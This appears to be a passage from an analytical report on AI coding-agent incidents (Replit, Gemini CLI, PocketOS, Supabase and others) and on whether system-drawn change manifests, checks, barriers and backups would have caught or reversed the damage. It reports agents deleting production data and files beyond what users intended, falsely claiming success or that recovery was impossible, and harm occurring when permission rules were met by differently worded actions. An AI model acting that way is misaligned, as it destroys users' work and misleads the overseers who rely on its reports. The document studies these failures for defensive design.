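When a tool returns a false result, its maker has to fix the tool, and better instructions to the model won't help much. Cursor's staff first advised the user without PowerShell to add a rule telling the agent to write commands for cmd.exe. The agent followed the rule, but the output was still empty because Cursor kept sending the commands to PowerShell. Staff then conceded that there was no real workaround.

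If the agent never checked the state it had changed, the company that builds the product can require a check before the agent makes a claim, as Replit planned to do with its documentation. If the agent misread what it saw, the problem is mainly one for the model's developer, though clearer tool output would help. If the agent's report contradicted what it had seen, training and evaluation need to change. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators who credit a claim of success without checking the records reward the agent for its report rather than its work.

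A change manifest could expose the error in all of these situations, but only if it doesn't rely on the same faulty result as the agent. The Cursor faults illustrate this inference. For the user whose test file never appeared, a manifest compiled from Cursor's commands and exit statuses would have listed a new file, but a separate program that read the folder through the operating system would have found none. For the Mac user, that program would also have needed the folder's new name, because a check that used the old path could have failed just as silently.

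## When would a change manifest have helped, and when would it have come too late?

A change manifest would probably have prevented most of the wrong-target deletions if the software had shown it before running the command and waited for an answer. A list made after each command could have stopped Gemini CLI's agent partway through. In most of the other cases, a list made afterward could only have corrected the report and helped with recovery.

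Every entry in this table is an inference from the published accounts. Some cases have two rows because an error about the change and an error about recovery needed different entries.

| Case | False statement or belief | Entry that would have contradicted it | Earliest moment | What the user could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, deletion | The agent apparently believed the database was empty | Row counts for the live tables | Before | Refuse the command |
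| Replit, recovery | The agent said a rollback was impossible | The last checkpoint before the command | Before | Roll back at once |
| Gemini CLI, move | The agent said the files were in the new folder | No such folder on the desktop | Straight after the first command | Stop with every file still in place |
| Gemini CLI, recovery | The agent said the files were lost for good | Their new location on the C: drive | Straight after the moves | Move them back |
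| DataTalks.Club | The agent said Terraform would remove the duplicates cleanly | The live database among the resources to destroy | Before | Refuse, and restore the other state file |
| Supabase | The agent apparently believed it had given Prisma a safe address | 22 tables in use at that address | Before | Supply another address |
| The mirror | The agent apparently believed it was deleting only copies | 48,218 files in the live project | Before | Refuse |
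| PocketOS, deletion | The agent guessed that only staging would change | The production database on that volume | Before | Refuse |
| PocketOS, recovery | Crane suspected the data was gone | Railway's off-site backup | Before | Keep bookings on a temporary sheet until the restore |
| Davidov's photos | Davidov expected to lose only temporary Office files | A folder of photos among the items to delete | Before | Refuse |
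| Baude | The agent may have said nobody could restore the files | Dropbox's version history | Before | Restore them, as he did |
| Antigravity | The user could take "build successful" to cover the final files | Dozens of source files reduced to almost nothing | Before, if a trial ran on copies | Fix the script first |

Only the two Gemini CLI entries had to wait until a command had run. None of the entries had to wait until hand-over.

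### Lists made before the command

The list of planned changes helps most when one line would have looked badly out of place, such as a live database among leftovers or a folder of family photos among temporary files. This was the case with DataTalks.Club, Supabase, the mirror, PocketOS and Davidov's photos. ROGUE-AI, a catalog by Wang and colleagues, includes 72 incidents that caused harm in real use, and the most frequent cause was a wrong target, with 23 incidents.

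The list has to show the resolved target because a name can stay the same while the thing behind it changes. Wang and colleagues tested this with a tool whose description changed after the user approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the software checked a fingerprint of the description at every call. An attacker had changed that tool, but Grigorev's state file changed in much the same way by accident.

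A list of targets would have helped less in the other cases. Gupta would have approved the folder he had asked for. The Antigravity user would have seen about 54 source files, all of which the agent was supposed to edit, so only a trial run on copies could have exposed the problem. At Replit, the one database was the obvious target, and the warning sign would have been row counts falling to zero.

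Baude's case shows that a preview helps only if someone reads it before the change happens. He would surely have objected if he had seen his syllabus listed for deletion, but he was at lunch. The software would have had to hold the deletion until he came back, which seems an acceptable delay when the job is to update page references.

The drawback can be greater for other work. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, having a simulated user confirm actions cut the share of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna finished from 40% to 26%.

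### Checks between commands

A check after each step is useful when an early, harmless error in a chain of commands leads to a serious one later. Gemini CLI's missing folder is the clearest example. The archive that replaced Grigorev's state file is another, because production was still intact at that point.

A change manifest would have helped much less with the mirror or the Antigravity files, although both involved many small operations. The agent had put those operations in a script, so the software around it handled them as a single command. A check after that command would have found the damage only once all of it was done. To limit the damage, the check would have had to run inside the script, or the agent would have had to try the script on one file first. With Antigravity, the user would then have lost one source file.

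A check before each step could also catch an agent working from old information. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on eight-day-old project notes. It concluded that a website's login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild a feature that already existed. They recommend that agents read the current state before any high-impact edit, and that the software show proposed changes to critical files. In the Supabase case, reading the database at the "disposable" address would have shown that it contained users and reviews.

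### Lists at hand-over

The deletions in the table had already happened by hand-over, so a change manifest would have come too late to prevent them. With one, Lemkin could still have learned about the checkpoint and Gupta about the C: drive, and Crane could have been spared some of the weekend's uncertainty.

Late lists are much more useful when the harm builds up slowly. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35 MB development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created duplicate services. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. If the developer had read it, a hand-over list of each new service and its monthly price would have prevented nearly all of that loss.

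### A nine-second deletion

An agent can delete a database in nine seconds, which is faster than anyone can read a list, so a manifest would come too late to prevent the loss. Once the command had started, no list could have saved the PocketOS volume or the Supabase tables, and a person watching the mirror script would have saved only some of the files.

For recovery, though, the speed of the deletion hardly matters. Let *l* be the time until the list appears, *r* the time until somebody reads it and acts, and *w* the time for which a usable copy survives. All three start or follow on from the deletion, and the list can help if

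*l* + *r* < *w*

Suppose a change manifest appears a minute after a deletion and the user reads it the next morning, 15 hours later. If the provider erases data immediately, the recovery window *w* is zero and the manifest is useless. If the provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does, the user still has almost 33 hours to restore it, whether the deletion took nine seconds or nine minutes.

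In the Supabase case, a manifest produced after the change would have come too late, because Prisma left nothing to restore. That objection is weaker for PocketOS, where an off-site copy existed all along and the delay came from not knowing about it. The mirror case falls in between, because deleted files may stay on a disk for an unpredictable length of time.

### If the agent writes the manifest

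An agent that misunderstands what it did will repeat the error in its manifest. This objection applies to every case, and it is the reason to draw the entries from system records. Gupta's agent would have listed the files as being in the new desktop folder, and Replit's agent would have written "none" under means of recovery.

Al Hasan and Biswas reach a similar conclusion from their bug reports. They recommend "verifiable status reporting", in which the interface ties an agent's claims to command traces, diffs (line-by-line comparisons of files before and after a change) and checks of the system's state. The agent would have to supply evidence when it declared success, and stop safely if the verification failed.

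A change manifest would have helped when an agent falsely claimed to have reversed a configuration change. If the software had run Git's comparison itself and displayed the output beside the claim, the developer would have seen the changes immediately.

However, one kind of evidence cannot replace another. A command trace from Replit might have shown that a database command ran, but not how many records disappeared. Gemini CLI's trace showed a folder command that produced no error, and the user had to check the state of the desktop to see the problem. None of this evidence would necessarily have shown Lemkin that his data was recoverable. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend rollback checkpoints for high-impact tasks, but as a separate safeguard, so an interface could follow their advice on status reports and still leave the agent to guess whether recovery was possible.

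The agent can still write the summary. Yang and colleagues suggest that for each claim of success, it state the version concerned, the conditions of the check, the supporting record, and anything still unverified. One agent in their study tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest instead reporting the test with the stand-in and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked."

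That is a good report, and a user could act on it without a manifest. But it depends on the agent identifying the limits of its evidence. FaithDetector could catch some reports that claim more than the evidence supports, but it examines only the trace.

### A list that nobody reads

A list of 55,550 deleted files doesn't help a user who scrolls past it. Grouping the files by resolved location would have solved this for the mirror, and a simple count was enough to make Grigorev suspicious of his first Terraform plan. A manifest should also list deletions, overwrites and messages to other people first, since a user can usually remove an unwanted new file later.

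Software could do some of the reading as well. Before the task begins, the user could set a few limits, and the software could stop the agent at the first planned change that breaks one:

- **DataTalks.Club:** delete nothing created before today.
- **Supabase:** drop no tables that contain rows.
- **The mirror:** delete nothing whose resolved path is outside the mirror.

These rules are easy to write in hindsight. Grigorev would probably have thought of his, because he had already told the agent to spare production. The Supabase developer is less likely to have thought of a rule about dropping tables before asking an agent to repair some comparison pages. Toolmakers would have to supply sensible defaults.

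Approval requests have a similar problem, since people who see too many turn them off. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest varying permissions by task, with stricter controls for bug fixing and setup or configuration, which together account for more than 65% of the incidents they studied. This is reasonable, although their figures, like other incident counts, don't show how often each kind of task goes wrong.

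The objection is most convincing for records that no one is assigned to read, since a record helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The site's records held the tip, marked as spam, but police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

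### What the record doesn't cover

A manifest covers only the systems connected to it. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, an agent trying to fix an authorization error found secrets in a file on the developer's computer and put them in a web request, which left them in an outside company's logs. If the agent changed no files, a manifest of file changes would have been empty. That would be worse than having no manifest if the user took it to mean that nothing had happened.

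The same limit applies to listings of Gupta's two folders and to Railway's dashboard, which didn't show the backup that saved PocketOS. An accurate manifest would list the places the software had checked and state that it hadn't checked anywhere else.

A manifest can cover the right files and still miss an error if it checks the wrong property. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident involving iCloud placeholders, which stand in for files whose contents are stored online. An agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. The coding products Codex CLI and Claude Code both made this mistake in all three of their sessions. A placeholder could have the right checksum (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) and pass the user's own check, so a manifest that relied on the same checksum would have recorded a perfect copy. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, no longer made the mistake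 in the researchers' tests, but the manifest would still not detect it.

Even a complete and accurate list can support a false conclusion. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see every serious finding. The web page was still asking for 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect. A manifest would have shown this:

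| Operation | Exact target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter | Default limit on search results | 100 | 20,000 |

Every field in the manifest is correct, and a user who read it would have trusted the agent's false claim more. Only running the search would have exposed the problem.

This objection therefore holds for the secrets, the placeholders and most claims that a piece of software now works, but not for DataTalks.Club, Supabase or the mirror, where the relevant records were easy to access and the difficulty was getting someone to look at them in time.

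### Separate databases and independent backups

For most of the production deletions, stronger barriers would have been better than a manifest, because they don't require anyone to read a list at the right moment. With a separate development database, Replit's agent could not have reached Lemkin's contacts. A token actually limited to domain names could not have deleted the PocketOS volume. A second AWS account would have kept Grigorev's course platform out of the agent's reach, and the Supabase developer could have given the agent a test copy.

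Wang and colleagues also recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent can't use. In their experiments, technical limits such as restricted credentials, spending caps and lists of permitted actions kept harm to 26 of 730 sessions across five models. That result combines several kinds of limit, so it doesn't show how well restricted credentials work alone.

The limits were also easier to get around when they depended on an action's form. The researchers wrote variants that caused the same harm in a slightly different way, such as through a path the rule didn't list, and harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions. This is another argument for resolved targets. A rule against deleting the live database should apply to the database itself, whatever address or command the agent uses.

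The objection is weaker for files on a person's own computer. Gupta, Baude and the Antigravity user had no production credentials to withhold from the agent, and each had asked it to change real files. Independent backups would have helped, as Dropbox did for Baude, but they wouldn't have prevented the agents' mistakes. Gupta could have restored his files from a backup while the originals sat unnoticed on the C: drive.

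Barriers also don't prevent false reports of ordinary work. An agent kept away from production could still push a change to the wrong repository and report "Done", and a manifest would show the wrong destination. So the best argument for manifests may be routine work, where the agent has permission and the user only needs to know what it changed. To guard against serious incidents, a company with a limited budget should separate its databases and test its backups first.

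### Recovery without the agent

In *Remediation*, Vanlightly assumes that agents will make mistakes despite any effort to prevent them. He argues that builders should therefore plan the recovery before they let an agent act, by asking which actions they can undo, how they would detect a harmful one, and whether the agent should do the repair at all.

Vanlightly doubts that an agent should attempt its own repairs, because its picture of the system can drift from the real one and it would then plan the repairs from that wrong picture. After reading the Gemini CLI transcript, he wasn't sure he would want that agent even to try, in case it did more damage. He mistakenly thought the move commands had destroyed the files, but his argument still holds, because an agent that didn't know where the files were could not have put them back.

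Baude's agent suggested Dropbox for recovery, and the Supabase agent stopped its work and reported the damage. Agents can evidently give useful advice about recovery, but it is riskier to let them perform it.

Vanlightly borrows his safeguards from databases and file systems:

- **Journaling:** the system records each operation before carrying it out.
- **Versioned data:** the system keeps the old version whenever something changes.
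- **Append-only logs:** the system adds corrections to the end and never overwrites earlier entries.
- **Read-only backups:** the agent can't alter or delete them.

Journaling partly overcomes the objection about speed. If the system must store an entry before it deletes anything, even a nine-second deletion leaves a complete record. The entry doesn't prevent the loss, though, and to restore the data the system must also have saved the old contents. For about 54 source files, that would have taken almost no time or space, and the Antigravity user would have kept the work done since the last commit. For a large database, copying everything before each command would be impractical, but snapshots and branches of the kind Neon provides preserve the old contents without a full copy.

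Some actions cannot be undone. Vanlightly gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read. The leaked secrets cannot be made secret again either, but the developer could replace them, and a manifest entry would show which ones.

The Stack's *you can restart an ai agent can you undo what it did* makes a related case for tools that reverse an agent's specific actions. Restoring everything to an earlier point also removes good work. The Antigravity user lost recent edits this way, and Lemkin may have lost some rewritten pages. To reverse only the bad change, a tool needs the exact target and its previous value, both of which the manifest records. A manifest that nobody reads at hand-over could therefore still be useful a week later as input to such a tool.

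### Do people catch errors sooner?

No known study from 2026 has tested whether users who see records like these catch an agent's errors sooner. Yang and colleagues, who propose attaching evidence to reports, write that the effect on people's decisions "remains to be tested." They note that developers already use agents' summaries to decide what to inspect. This shows that people read some kind of account, but not that a better one would change what they accept.

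The ROGUE-AI warnings provide indirect evidence at best, because agents, not people, read them, but they suggest that showing the facts isn't enough. Wang and colleagues had a model examine 164 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash had caused harm. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard. In 15, it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

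The timing results also suggest that a last-second warning can come too late. The researchers replayed the decision in 208 harmful sessions with a warning added either to the first tool output or to the last one before the harmful step. In 53 sessions, the warning at least halved the harm in either position. In another 19, only the early warning did, and in 6, only the late one. If people respond similarly, a list that appears just before a deletion may come after the user has already decided what the command will do.

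Grigorev's case is the closest thing to a test of how a person uses a change manifest. He spotted the problem in the first Terraform plan, but apparently never read the second.
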